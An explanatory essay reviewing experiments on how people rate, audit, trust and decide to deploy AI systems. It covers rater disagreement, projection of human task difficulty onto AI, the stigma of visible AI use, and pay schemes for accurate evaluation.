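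People in a crowd can also all overlook the same problem. Participants gave the lowest priority to cases about gender identity. In the name-tag scenario, every non-binary character made their own tag, yet the case ranked 276th out of 306. Participants often found such choices believable, but the study does not establish why these cases ranked so low.

These participants were not professional auditors, and they saw only short descriptions of simulated behaviour. Professionals may have fixed standards, such as the US four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates across protected groups. An auditor who applies a numerical threshold has to report a large difference whether or not it surprises her. The participants had no such threshold, and they gave larger differences more priority only in the cases about political ideology.

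### Do raters' background and politics change the verdict?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each rated five AI answers to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. The answers came from a model without safety filters, so participants saw more offensive material than most chatbots produce.

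Men rated the answers 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotyped than women did. Conservatives rated them about 28% more sensitive and 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, but the two groups' toxicity ratings did not differ significantly. Black participants rated the answers 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings and probably describe differences in odds rather than in average scores.

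Studies of social media posts find a different pattern. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), annotators labelled posts about US elections, and those further to the right were more likely to apply the label "hate speech", though the correlation was only about 0.14. Ideology was more strongly associated with the label "speculation" (0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1). *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) linked sharply divided verdicts on toxicity and hate speech to annotators' ethnicity in all but one dataset, while the effect of age varied by dataset. People's politics may thus affect one label and not another, and results for posts may not carry over to chatbot answers.

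A rater's group still doesn't predict her verdict well. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.38 among women and the same among men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. A developer who hires equal numbers of men and women and then treats each half as having one opinion is overgeneralizing, as people do when they assume all algorithms are alike.

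Ali and colleagues also report disagreement in 85.3% of cases, but they count any difference on the five-point scale as disagreement, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree".

### When is a difference between raters a bias?

If two raters disagree about whether a dose of medicine is safe, at least one of them is wrong, because the answer depends on pharmacology and not on the raters' politics or background. No such fact settles whether a joke about wives is offensive, so raters who disagree about it may all be judging carefully.

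*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement about whether an AI output is safe. Each calls for a different response, but a majority vote settles the disagreement the same way whatever the cause. Raters may misunderstand the task, for instance by judging the user's request instead of the chatbot's reply, in which case they need better training. The rules may be ambiguous, as when it is unclear whether a ban on offensive language covers a history lesson that quotes a slur, and the developer should then clarify them. Or raters may hold different values, and the developer has to decide how to take them into account.

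To learn why raters disagree, Oesterling and colleagues fit a simple model to each rater's past verdicts. The model records which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text and estimates which concepts lead that rater to call a text unsafe. In tests on AI raters, these models predicted more than 80% of verdicts. A developer could use them to see, for example, that one rater objects to any mention of a weapon while another objects only to instructions for using one. The developer would still have to find out whether the two raters read the rules differently or hold different values.

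Developers can test for bias even when there is no correct answer, by changing something that nobody thinks should matter. If a rater finds a joke harmless as a paragraph but offensive as a list, the layout has influenced her, and she probably wouldn't defend that. Changing "wives" to "husbands" in a joke gives a result that is harder to interpret. A rater who changes her verdict may be inconsistent, or she may believe that jokes about women do more harm, and can argue for that view. Asking for her reasons helps only to a point, because people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision, according to psychological research cited by Oesterling and colleagues.

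In Ali and colleagues' experiments, training a chatbot on every rater's score reduced toxicity about 53% more than training it on the majority's verdict. That supports keeping minority opinions in the data, but it doesn't settle whose idea of toxicity the chatbot should follow.

Clearer rules cannot always resolve disagreement between raters. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that a chatbot should encourage freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood. Raters will apply those words inconsistently until someone defines them, and that person will have to choose between the raters' values.

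## How do people decide on deployment from a few examples?

Raters and auditors judge answers a system has already given, but whoever decides whether to deploy it has to predict how it will handle new work. For example, a hospital's head of radiology might watch a program read twenty X-rays without a mistake. If she buys it, it will read thousands, including some unlike any of those twenty.

Twenty correct readings are only weak evidence that the program rarely makes mistakes. Even if the supplier picked the X-rays at random, a program that misreads 14% of them would read all twenty correctly about 5% of the time. To rule out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence, she would need about 300 correct readings in a row.

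Few people test a system thoroughly, so they make assumptions about which abilities go together. This usually works with people. A student who can explain what a haiku is can normally recognise one, so a teacher can learn a lot from one question. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such a test is valid for a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do. In its experiments, models often explained a concept correctly and then misapplied it.

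*Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) compared more than 80 models on 37 benchmarks. Some abilities that people assume go together in humans were uncorrelated in the models. The comparison included few models with more than 50 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the largest ones.

### Easy for people, hard for ChatGPT

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI systems. They call this assumption human projection. It starts from a sensible way of judging people, inferring their general ability from their results on tasks of known difficulty.

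Suppose a strong student solves 99% of easy problems and 80% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 90% and 20%. The weak student is ten times as likely to fail an easy problem, but only four times as likely to fail a hard one, so failing an easy problem is the stronger sign of weakness. Solving a hard problem is a much stronger sign of ability than solving an easy one.

The trouble starts when people apply human difficulty to AI. In the researchers' model, a task's perceived difficulty for AI is

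λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (actual difficulty for AI),

where λ runs from 0 for no projection to 1 for complete projection.

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test and measured each one's difficulty by the share of online test-takers who got it wrong. An August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those almost everyone got right.

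In the first experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's performance on ten problems each, and another 222 predicted the performance of a randomly chosen person. Participants could earn 10 cents for each prediction, with a better chance of earning it if the prediction was more accurate. Those predicting ChatGPT's performance gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. Their average prediction of 80% was nearly right, but they misjudged which problems it was likely to fail.

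The researchers then showed participants how ChatGPT had done on one more problem and let them revise their prediction of whether it would solve a different, hard problem. In the regression estimates, a success on one of the hardest problems raised the prediction about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered it about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Participants showed the same pattern when making predictions about people, where it makes sense.

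Projection may be a reasonable starting point for somebody who knows little about the system, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not insist on calling it a bias. Participants seem to have pictured ChatGPT as a person who is very good at maths. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, predictions of human performance fell as problems got harder, almost exactly as the predictions about ChatGPT did.

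### Adopting AI for everything or for nothing

Someone who thinks in terms of general ability will see an AI system do better than people at one task and conclude that it is better all round, even if it is worse at another task. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that in their model, a person who fully projects human patterns of ability onto AI never settles on using it for only one of two tasks, even when that is the best choice.

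They tested this with 117 online participants and two sets of maths problems. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to a person or the AI, saw each result and earned three cents per success. They then chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind, with up to $2 at stake. The success rates imply these expected scores:

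| Final choice | Expected correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People for both kinds | 10.1 |
| AI for grade-school problems only | 8.9 |
| AI for high-school problems only | 14.4 |
| AI for both kinds | 13.2 |

Half the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name and a human-like logo whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The others worked with a "black box" that the instructions described in impersonal language. In the Morgan group, 34% chose AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black box group, and 55% made the best choice, compared with 73%. The human-like presentation apparently encouraged people to expect a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

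Some participants who chose AI for everything may not have been projecting. A participant who split the 30 grade-school problems evenly between people and the AI would, by chance alone, see the AI do at least as well as people about 30% of the time. Chance can't easily explain the difference between the two presentations, but even 60 observed results can be too few to tell whether people or the AI do better. An earlier sample of 309 people also chose AI for everything less often with the black box, but they did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of them had misjudged which set people found harder, so they labelled the sets by school level for the second sample.

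Choosing AI for everything lost 1.2 expected answers, whereas refusing AI altogether lost 4.3. The researchers picked the success rates to make over-adoption likely, so the experiment does not show which mistake is more common or more harmful elsewhere.

### Strange mistakes on a parenting website

The field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData.org that matches a parent's question to one of many prewritten answers checked by people. When Dewey fails, it usually gives a good answer to the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one or recommend baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person is more likely to make the first mistake.

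Dreyfuss and Raux recruited 905 people who were parents, expecting a child or trying for one. All read three real exchanges in which Dewey was helpful and two in which it wasn't. Half saw failures that other parents had rated as understandable for a human, and the other half saw stranger failures that those parents had rated as equally useless. The strange failures lowered participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80% more than the understandable ones did, and lowered their trust 75% more.

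At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen strange failures, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15 people) used it. Because so few people used Dewey, the result for actual use is much less certain than the result for link choice.

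Both groups judged the same chatbot, and its accuracy did not depend on which failures they read. A manager running a trial may similarly reject a system because one mistake looked absurd, when she should consider how often it makes mistakes.

### How a better model can do worse

People judge from a question's subject as well as its difficulty. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how much seeing one answer changes people's expectations about other questions. Participants recruited on Prolific estimated the chance that a language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles, and paid participants a flat $2.50, with no bonus for accuracy.

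For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The pattern of changes was fairly predictable. A mistake in chemistry lowered expectations about metabolism, while a correct answer about a television sitcom didn't change expectations about arithmetic. According to a model trained on the judgements, people had a 46% chance of revising their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

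The argument for why this matters starts with the share of correct answers among the questions that people actually give a system:

deployed performance = Σ h(x) × t(x).

Here h(x) is the share of the system's work that consists of question x, and t(x) is 1 if the system answers x correctly and 0 if not. An ordinary benchmark fixes h in advance, but in practice people choose the questions according to what they believe about the system.

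Suppose two models both get all arithmetic right. The first can do nothing else, and its user realises this and gives it only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it solve a multivariable problem and gives it all three kinds of question. With 100 questions of each kind, the first model gets 100 right and none wrong, and the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The second model is at least as good on every kind of question, but its user is worse off if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

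Vafa and colleagues used their estimates of what people would believe to look for this effect in eight models. For a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. For a user who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca scored best, at 0.392. The differences at the 99% level are small, and the scores come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions.

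The measure is also narrower than total harm. At the 99% level, it depends almost entirely on how confident people were, on average, about the questions a model got wrong, so making fewer mistakes barely improves a model's score. Suppose one model gets 20% of questions wrong and people trust it on 63% of those, while another gets 60% wrong and people trust it on 61% of those. The first scores worse, although it would mislead people on 13% of all questions and the second on 37%. The result is good evidence that people are no better at foreseeing a strong model's mistakes than a weak one's, but it doesn't show that a hospital would be safer with the weak one.

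### Do the findings hold for newer models?

The models in both projects are now old, but newer models are still uneven in ability. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. A manager who saw either model write good software would be wrong to assume it could count loops. These scores may soon be out of date, though, given how quickly the ARC-AGI-3 record rose.

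People's assumptions may be changing too. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid to use an AI tool after seeing it make errors on either easy or hard tasks. More errors reduced use. In an exploratory analysis, the difficulty of the failed tasks affected use mainly among participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI. Perhaps people who follow the subject have learned not to expect AI to struggle with the same tasks people do. That would be reassuring about specialist evaluators, but the result is exploratory and needs to be replicated.

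Some people carry expectations about an AI system from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 participants used a simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with its accuracy fixed at a different level for each task. Participants whose final estimate of its accuracy on one task was 10 points higher began the next task with an estimate 3–4 points higher. Within a task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction as they saw results, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence) would have moved them. Someone deciding on deployment can therefore keep a mistaken first impression despite considerable evidence against it.

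### Being seen to rely on AI

People deciding whether to use an AI may care about how their decision looks, as well as whether it is right. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. Each worker received $10, and the best 30%, chosen on the advice of a human resources (HR) specialist, would get a second job at double the rate. Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while others knew that she would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

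Workers switched answers in 30.5% of cases when the specialist couldn't see their AI use and in 26.2% when she could. Their final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% when she could see it. Workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

This happened even though everyone knew the specialist had been told to pick whoever would be most accurate on the same AI-assisted task. Assuring the specialist that the workers had strong track records, and telling the workers that the specialist knew this, did not help. When Almog let workers choose which trait their public feedback would praise, the share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled if the feedback also disclosed their AI use.

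The workers' fear had some basis. Almog later asked rehired workers to rate one another, and each rater's pay depended on the other worker's accuracy in the second job. The raters penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

Being judged on their AI use can lead people to use AI less even when the judgment doesn't affect their pay. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, gave 220 Prolific participants a similar task with a possible $5 bonus for accuracy, followed by a short video call. For half of them, the caller would also compare their AI use with the average. This comparison had no effect on pay, but it reduced AI use by 4.5 percentage points and accuracy by 2.7.

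These people were deciding whether to follow advice on one image at a time, not whether to buy a system. But managers making a purchase decision often run a trial first and look at how much their staff use the product. If staff know that their manager can see their usage, they may use the product less than they should, and then both the usage figures and the measured benefit will be too low.

Staff can also have private reasons to use AI too much. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) shows in theory that a worker who finds a task tiring will delegate it to AI more often than is good for the organisation, especially if the AI's performance is uneven. How much staff use a system therefore doesn't prove whether it works.

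### Blame

Officials answer for their mistakes in public, and AI could make this harder or easier for them. An official who makes a mistake by overriding a program may look reckless, while one who makes a mistake by following it may look lazy, or may be able to say that the program recommended it.

The available evidence comes from courts. Almog cites a study by Albright suggesting that algorithmic recommendations may shield judges from blame for visible mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, whom Almog also cites, found that judges used such recommendations differently when they faced more public scrutiny. But that scrutiny was closely tied to the timing of re-election, so the study can't separate the effect of concern about appearances from that of career incentives.

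Ignoring good advice may make decisions considerably worse. In one bail court that Angelova and colleagues studied, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This result doesn't show why they overrode it; they may have been protecting themselves or been overconfident. The idea that blame affects how managers choose AI systems is plausible but remains mostly a guess.

### Do graver consequences justify more caution?

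Someone deciding whether to deploy a model might reasonably demand more confidence in one that reads X-rays than in one that suggests recipes. Vafa and colleagues' 99% user demands this higher confidence. But their measure treats not using the model as harmless, even though in a hospital someone else would then have to read the X-ray.

Suppose that radiologists miss 5% of urgent cases and the program misses 3%. If a missed case does ten times as much harm as the head of radiology had thought, then using the program also prevents ten times as much harm as she had thought. More serious consequences are therefore not by themselves a reason to prefer the radiologists. Preferring them anyway would be algorithm aversion, which does the most harm when missed cases are most serious.

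Higher stakes do give her a reason to check the 3% figure by testing the program more, and on her own patients. If the figure comes from a small trial, or from patients unlike hers, the true rate could be higher than 5%, and acting on a wrong estimate does more harm when lives depend on it. A program can also repeat the same mistake in every similar case, whereas several radiologists are less likely to all make it.

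### Labels and records

Facts about a particular system should lead people to judge it less by its category, but some descriptions only lead them to judge it by a different category. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,167 participants had financial incentives and could use algorithms in financial or healthcare tasks. They used an algorithm more when it was labeled "learning", meaning that its predictions improved over time. Once the accuracy of its advice passed a certain threshold, use also rose more with the label than without it.

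This fits Dai and colleagues' view that people distrust AI because they think it can't learn from mistakes. But describing a system as "learning" is a flawed remedy, because the word doesn't tell anyone how accurate the system is now. A supplier could use it to describe a poor product, and buyers who used the product more as a result would go from avoiding AI to over-relying on it.

A measured record is better than a few examples, but an overall average can hide differences between tasks that matter to the decision. In Dreyfuss and Raux's adoption experiment, the AI's score of 66% was worse than people's on one set of problems and far better on the other. A participant who knew only the overall averages, 66% for the AI and about 50% for people, would have used the AI for everything. Separate results for each kind of task, alongside those of the people who do it now, would have shown when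 to use the AI.

When a system is almost good enough, the decider may be able to use it with human checking instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* finds that human checking is most valuable in these borderline cases and least valuable when the system is terrible or perfect.

Almog describes one case in which professionals did benefit from working with an algorithm. Grimon and Mills (2025) studied child protection workers who decided whether to send an investigator to a family. The workers were trained on what they could judge better than the algorithm and what it could judge better. They knew, for example, that it used only the family's background and not the details of the call. Their managers also encouraged them to consult it openly in team meetings, which may have removed the embarrassment that Almog's freelancers felt. Because the workers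 received both training and encouragement, it is unclear which helped.

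## Does paying for accuracy reduce these biases?

Training people to work with an algorithm takes time, so an employer may prefer to pay them for correct judgements. In the evaluator model, a bonus helps if it makes people examine the work more closely and they learn something new by doing so. Psychologists tested a similar idea on stereotypes of people long before anyone tested it on judgements of AI.

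### A stake in the other person

Neuberg and Fiske (1987), in *Motivational Influences on Impression Formation*, told students that they would work with a man who had been in hospital with schizophrenia. Some students could win a prize for their joint work with him, and others for their own work alone. Those whose prize depended on him paid more attention to information about him as an individual, and their liking for him rested more on that information and less on his diagnosis. In another experiment, asking participants to form an accurate impression had a similar effect without a shared prize.

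The experiments show that people with something at stake look more closely at the individual, but not that they judge him more accurately, because nobody checked their impressions against a correct answer. Someone who has to work with a stranger also has reason to hope that he is competent. A hospital that has already signed a contract with a software supplier is in a similar position, and may read the error reports too kindly.

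The effect also seems to require spare attention. Pendry and Macrae (1994), in *Stereotypes and Mental Life*, asked participants to form an impression of an elderly woman, and had some of them keep a long number in mind at the same time. Participants whose reward depended on her formed less stereotyped impressions, but only if they had no number to remember. A rater with three minutes per answer and a long rulebook to apply may fall back on her opinion of chatbots even if she wants to judge each answer on its merits.

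### Very large stakes

Large prizes may not work much better than small ones. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi four kinds of problem that people often get wrong. For correct answers, they offered nothing, an ordinary laboratory payment, or more than a month's income. The largest reward made participants take about 40% longer, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all.

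One of the problems tested base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is in a group. That is roughly the opposite of relying too much on a category, so we can't directly infer from the result how money would affect a rater who thinks all chatbots are alike. The result does show that people can work much harder for a reward without finding a better way to reason, so a rater with a mistaken method may just apply it more carefully.

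### A bonus for checking an AI's figures

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a bonus on 2,784 crowd workers in the US. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the worker said whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures, so they controlled which were wrong. Everyone earned £1.95, and half the workers could earn another £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

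The bonus made no meaningful difference to workers' accuracy, to the share of wrong figures they accepted or to the share of correct figures they rejected. The sample was large enough for a two-point difference in accuracy between two other groups to be statistically significant, so the study would probably have detected a gain of four or five points from the bonus.

The bonus was small, though. An average worker had a one-in-ten chance of winning it, so its expected value was 7.5 pence. Even if extra care had doubled that chance, the expected gain would have been only another 7.5 pence, or about half a minute's basic pay.

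It was also a tournament, so workers who thought they had no hope of reaching the top tenth, or who felt sure of a place in it, had no reason to try harder. Paying a few pence for each correct verdict would have given everyone a reason to take care over every table.

Difficulty may have mattered more than either. Workers caught 82% of the figures that contained a slip such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of those that violated a definition in the instructions. In one table the AI's figure was correct, but recognising this required understanding two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers got it right. Paying for accuracy can motivate workers to reread the numbers, but it is less likely to teach them carbon accounting. The basic definitions did, however, appear at the bottom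 of every screen.

Beck and colleagues also suggest that workers were already doing their best, and report that some sent messages saying the task itself motivated them. But half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and this extra step did change their behavior. They rejected fewer figures than the others, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. Accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and a fuller analysis found no difference. The extra step may have had an effect when the bonus did not because it came up at every rejection, while the bonus was a remote possibility at the end.

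### Are sceptics better at finding errors?

About 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a lower opinion of AI caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. It made no difference whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong. Category-based judgement would produce this pattern, because workers would be judging the AI by their opinion of AI in general rather than by its own record. But the early figures may also have made no difference because nobody told workers whether they were right, so workers could learn from them only by noticing the errors themselves.

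The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that affect their work. Only 39% of survey respondents came back for the task. Workers who had never taken the survey performed much like the enthusiasts.

The mix of tables also gave an advantage to workers who tended to reject figures. Four of the last seven tables, which determined accuracy, had wrong figures, so rejecting everything would have scored 57% and accepting everything 43%. Sceptics rejected more correct figures as well as more wrong ones.

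For example, a sceptic who rejects 75% of wrong figures and 30% of correct ones would average 73% accuracy on Beck's seven tables, while an enthusiast who rejects 65% of wrong figures and 20% of correct ones would average 71%. If only one figure in ten were wrong, the sceptic would score about 71% and the enthusiast 79%. An employer whose AI system is usually right could therefore end up with worse checkers if she hired sceptics because of this experiment.

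### A more generous bonus

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) offered raters more money without making them compete for it. The raters, recruited on Prolific, could search the web while checking whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. Raters in the bonus groups received an extra hour's pay if they rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% right.

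The researchers focused on 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was unsure. Raters working without its help were right 67.3% of the time without a bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. On the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong, which were also harder for people, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% with the bonus. That result was barely significant (p = 0.049) and was one of several comparisons, so it needs repeating. Since overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, accuracy on the remaining sentences must have fallen by about a point.

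Other raters saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict. On sentences where the verdict was wrong, they did considerably worse than raters who worked alone, with or without a bonus. Seeing this material roughly halved the odds of a correct rating on these sentences without a bonus, and cut them by about two-thirds with one. The drop was larger with a bonus partly because unassisted raters did better on these sentences when they had a bonus. The comparison with a bonus is also not quite fair, because the assisted raters did the task a week later than the unassisted ones. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which larger rewards did reduce over-reliance.

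The 80% threshold may have weakened the incentive. Raters in comparable groups judged about 36 sentences each. A rater who is right 68% of the time has about a 7% chance of getting at least 80% of 36 sentences right, but a 38% chance of getting at least five out of six. A rater who understands this should stop after six sentences, even though the employer wants more ratings. Paying for each correct rating would avoid this problem.

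Experience seems to have raised accuracy more than money did. In a later round, when many of the raters had practised the task, unassisted accuracy on the same 280 sentences was 74.1%. Some weaker raters may have dropped out by then, so practice may not explain all of the improvement.

### When pay increases reliance on AI

Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, found a clearer effect of pay. Almost 1,500 people estimated prices. Some received a fixed sum, some earned more for performing well individually, and some competed in a tournament. Both forms of performance pay made participants spend longer on the task and rely more on an algorithm's advice. Because the tournament changed behaviour here, the tournament format alone does not explain why Beck and colleagues found no effect.

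The two tasks required different kinds of effort. Someone who has no idea what an item costs can improve her estimate by moving it towards good advice, which is easy once she cares about the result. A worker who checks an AI's figure has to find the error herself, and the AI's suggestion itself may mislead her.

Incentives do not always make people rely more on advice, and relying more is an improvement only if the advice is good enough. *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an earlier abstract of the same research by Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, contrasts its result with experiments from 1986 and 1990 in which financial incentives led people to put in unproductive effort instead of relying on a helpful algorithm. People who badly want the reward may feel they should earn it by thinking for themselves.

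### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that ordinary accuracy pay can itself encourage over-reliance. Their argument needs no bias at all. A person can accept an AI's answer at no cost or work out her own with some effort. Let P_AI and P_H be the chances that the AI and the person are right, γ the reward for a correct answer, β the penalty for a wrong one and λ the cost of the effort. She does best to accept the AI's answer if

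P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

If she earns 6 pence for a correct answer, loses nothing for a wrong one and would give up a penny to avoid the effort, the last term is 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. She should then accept the answer of an AI that is right 64% of the time, even though she would be right 80% of the time on her own. At 60 pence per correct answer, the last term falls to less than 2 points.

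One remedy is to pay a bonus, θ, for correct answers that people work out themselves. The condition then becomes

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ) / (γ + β).

The distortion disappears when θ, the bonus for solving a question alone, equals λ/P_H, or 1.25 pence in the example. A larger bonus makes her too reluctant to accept the AI's answer. If the employer pays 3 pence for any correct answer and another 3 pence for solving it alone, she expects 3.8 pence from her own attempt after subtracting the effort, but only 3 pence from accepting the answer of an AI that never makes mistakes.

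Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs with an AI's suggestions. Every group earned money for correct answers and could earn at most £1.80. One group could earn a bonus on any photograph, and another only on photographs where the AI's confidence was low.

| Payment scheme | Pay for a correct answer | Bonus for solving it alone | AI suggestions accepted | Accuracy | Photographs completed |
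|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 6p | None | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every photograph | 3p | 3p | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus where the AI was unsure | 3p | 6p | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Reliance fell a lot under both bonuses, though perhaps by less than the table suggests. The researchers gave more weight to participants whose behaviour varied less, so those who almost never accepted a suggestion probably counted for more. The separate figures for three types of photograph imply acceptance rates closer to 21% and 33% in the two bonus groups.

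Accuracy was only one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations, higher under the targeted bonus. The researchers report this gain as significant, with a t statistic of 5.04, but with 60 people in each group a difference of that size should give a t statistic of about 0.5. The gain is therefore best treated as unproven. People also worked more slowly under the targeted bonus. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs completed gives about 15 correct answers per person, compared with 16 under ordinary accuracy pay.

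On photographs where people usually beat the AI, participants scored 57.3% with the targeted bonus and 49.9% without it. A bonus ought to help on these photographs, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance.

Some participants collected the bonus by copying the AI. They could see its suggestion before choosing whether to solve a photograph themselves, so they could choose "solve" and enter the same answer. The rate of such matches was 45% when every photograph carried a bonus, 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% with none. Many of the matches may have been honest, since a participant and the AI would agree whenever both were right. But several participants said they had copied the AI's answers for the money.

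### Paying people to look for a particular bias

In *Bias in Algorithm‐Assisted Decision‐Making*, Li and Fan rewarded people for identifying and correcting an algorithm's biased predictions. In the first of two experiments, this reduced bias compared with a control group and left accuracy about the same. In the second, this reward's advantage over paying for accuracy depended on participants' need for cognition (how much they like effortful thinking), and those with a higher need for cognition reduced bias further.

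People offered such a reward also learn what to look for. With a bonus for accuracy, they have to discover where they go wrong, and most people do not know which mistakes they tend to make. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the hint rather than the money. The experiments also dealt with the algorithm's bias, so they do not show whether people can correct their own prejudice about AI. An employer might try a similar reward by paying raters to find cases where they scored the same answer differently under two labels.

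Across these experiments, paying people had the clearest effect when they could easily do what was rewarded, such as moving towards a price estimate or clicking "solve". It had little effect when earning the reward required knowledge they lacked. Holstein and colleagues cite earlier research by Ho and colleagues that found the same pattern in crowd work, where performance pay raised quality only on tasks where more effort could improve the work.

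Studies pay participants differently, which makes finer comparisons difficult. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on decisions that crowd workers made with AI. About half described a bonus on top of basic pay, and most of the rest mentioned only basic pay. Researchers usually gave no reason for the amount they chose.

### Paying for an honest probability

A yes-or-no verdict hides how sure the rater is. An employer who wants to know can ask for the probability that an answer is correct and pay according to a scoring rule, which is a formula that compares the report with the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the answer turns out to be correct and 0 if it doesn't, and the rater earns, in pounds,

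1 − (report − outcome)².

If a rater believes an answer has a 0.7 probability of being correct and reports 0.7, she earns 91 pence when it is correct and 51 pence when it isn't, so she expects to earn 0.7 × 91 + 0.3 × 51 = 79 pence. If she exaggerates and reports 1, she earns £1 or nothing and expects to earn 70 pence. In general, reporting r when she believes p lowers her expected payment by (r − p)² pounds, so her expected payment is highest when she reports exactly what she believes. Economists call a payment rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

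However, small distortions cost a rater little. If she dislikes the developer and reports 0.6 instead of 0.7, she loses a penny, which she might accept even if her grudge is mild. At ten times the stakes, the same distortion costs her 10 pence.

The rule also rewards her for checking the answer. If she checks until she is certain, her expected earnings rise from 79 pence to £1. That gives her a reason to check if it takes a minute, but probably not if it takes an hour, so the employer has to consider how long checking takes when setting the payments.

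A scoring rule encourages raters to report their beliefs honestly, but those beliefs can still be wrong. Suppose a rater believes that half of a chatbot's legal answers are correct, when 80% are. She will report 0.5 for each answer she can't check and earn, on average, 9 pence less per answer than if she had reported 0.8. A larger bonus won't correct her belief unless the employer also shows her the outcomes.

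### When nobody knows the right answer

All these payments require a known correct answer, which no specialist can provide for a question like whether a condolence message is tactful. A common substitute is to pay raters for agreeing with one another. This works well if raters have only their perception of quality in common, but badly if they also share a prejudice, because they are then paid for agreeing on that too.

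Paying raters to agree with each other can reward them for repeating a stereotype, even when they have just seen evidence against it. For example, raters might believe that only 10% of a developer's answers are good, and each might recognise a good or bad answer correctly 80% of the time. A rater who likes one of the answers should still expect only a 38% chance that a colleague will like it too. If the employer pays £1 for agreement, she can expect to earn 62 pence by calling the answer bad and 38 pence by saying she likes it.

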